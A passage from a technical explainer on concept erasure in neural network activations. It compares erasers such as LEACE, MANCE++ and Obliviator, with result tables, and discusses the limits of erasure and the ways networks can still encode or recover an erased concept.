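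In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) instead edit activations repeatedly against a refitted neural probe. They restrict each edit to the directions in which nearby real activations vary, because edits in other directions are more likely to damage unrelated information. The fullest version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and then removes the largest difference between the class covariances. They tested it on 13 language models and three concepts: gender, whether a response is safe, and sycophancy. The table shows how far a new nonlinear probe scored above the majority guess when the eraser could lower accuracy on a second labelled concept by at most 3 percentage points.

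| Eraser | Points above the majority guess | Settings at chance, of those within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| LEACE and the largest covariance difference | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ without the restriction on directions | 9.8 | 11 of 30 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

Removing the largest covariance difference halved the leakage left by LEACE, so much of what nonlinear probes detected was probably quadratic. For the iterative methods, the researchers chose the best stopping point using the same test results they report, which makes the scores higher than they would be on new data. They also used only one type of probe and state that its failure doesn't guarantee that the concept can't be recovered.

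### How much of the cost is unavoidable?

When a concept and a task are associated, erasing the concept limits how accurate the network can be on the task. In He and colleagues' hospital data, 88% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, and 11% of patients without one do. A diagnosis that is independent of the tube must be positive equally often in both groups. If the groups were the same size, it would be wrong at least (88 − 11)/2 = 38.5% of the time.

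A simulation in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* built activations from three independent factors and made the concept depend more and more on the first. After erasure, a neural probe for the concept stayed at chance at every level of dependence. The first factor became harder to recover as the dependence grew, while the other two remained almost fully recoverable.

Much of the damage in real experiments comes from the eraser instead. The results below are all for BERT's representations of biographies, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time. The first five rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the last three from the October 2026 paper.

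| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator | About 56% | About 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | About 56% | About 61% |
| Reconstruction and independence | About 56% | About 74% |

At a gender accuracy of about 56%, profession accuracy ranges from 51% to 74%. The association between gender and profession is the same in every row, so it can explain a loss of at most about 6 points at this level of protection. The rest of the loss comes from erasers removing information they could have kept. Pont and Garth reach a similar conclusion. They separated the concept from the task before applying existing erasers, which raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.9 points at comparable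 leakage.

### Why complete erasure rules out use

Suppose the later layers receive only h. If h has the same distribution with and without the concept, then so does everything computed from h, including the output. If the two distributions are only approximately the same, so that no probe of any kind can beat 50% accuracy by more than ε on a balanced concept, then the earlier 2ε limit on what a binary linear classifier can leak applies to any output.

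An objective that blocks every nonlinear probe therefore can't produce a hidden code that the network uses to predict the concept. Producing such a code requires an objective that blocks only linear probes, such as Fel and colleagues' repeatedly refitted eraser, which left the product code in a form the next ReLU block could decode.

Each stronger target leaves the network fewer such codes. Equalising the covariances as well as the means would rule out both the XOR and the disc and ring, since their classes differ in covariance. A network could still use a code in which, for example, one class takes the values ±1 and the other takes 0 and ±√2. The backfiring experiments suggest that ordinary networks can learn to read codes of this kind, although in those experiments the eraser had put the information into the images. They don't show whether a network trained under a quadratic penalty would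 develop such a code itself.

### When the concept can still affect the output

Even when h is independent of a concept, an output computed from h can still respond to that concept in combination with another. Suppose h stores only whether a text has exactly one of food and country. As in the earlier coin-flip example of conditional leakage, h can be independent of country, and then an output that copies h can't be used to predict the country label. But adding a country to a text while leaving food unchanged always flips the output.

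In a network with a residual stream, an objective applied only to a block's output doesn't stop the concept from passing through the stream. Penalising the stream and the block separately isn't enough. Suppose the stream contains h₁ from the XOR code and the block adds h₂. Each is independent of the concept, but their sum is 0 when the concept is present and ±2 when it is absent, so the next layer can recover the concept from the sum. The objective has to cover the sum and any other skip connection around the layer.

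**Other token positions.** Attention lets a transformer combine activations from different tokens, so making each token's activation independent of the concept isn't enough either. For example, one token could hold h₁ and another h₂. Weak traces can also add up across tokens. If a probe can guess the concept with 55% accuracy from each of 101 tokens, and its errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. Liu and colleagues protected the last token, for example, but race could still be read from the average over the prompt.

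**Approximate independence.** If the Gaussian kernel has a fixed width σ, a network can lower HSIC by shrinking the concept's signal. If an activation h is σ when the concept is present and −σ when it is absent, the squared MMD is 1.96. Shrinking h to ±0.01σ lowers the squared MMD to 0.0008, but the next layer can recover the original signal by multiplying h by 100. Setting σ from the typical distance between activations prevents this when the whole activation shrinks, but doesn't help much when one small channel contains the concept and many larger channels determine the distances.

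A refitted probe may find that channel, but one kind of probe can miss information that another kind detects, as the October 2026 paper's tests on tweets showed.
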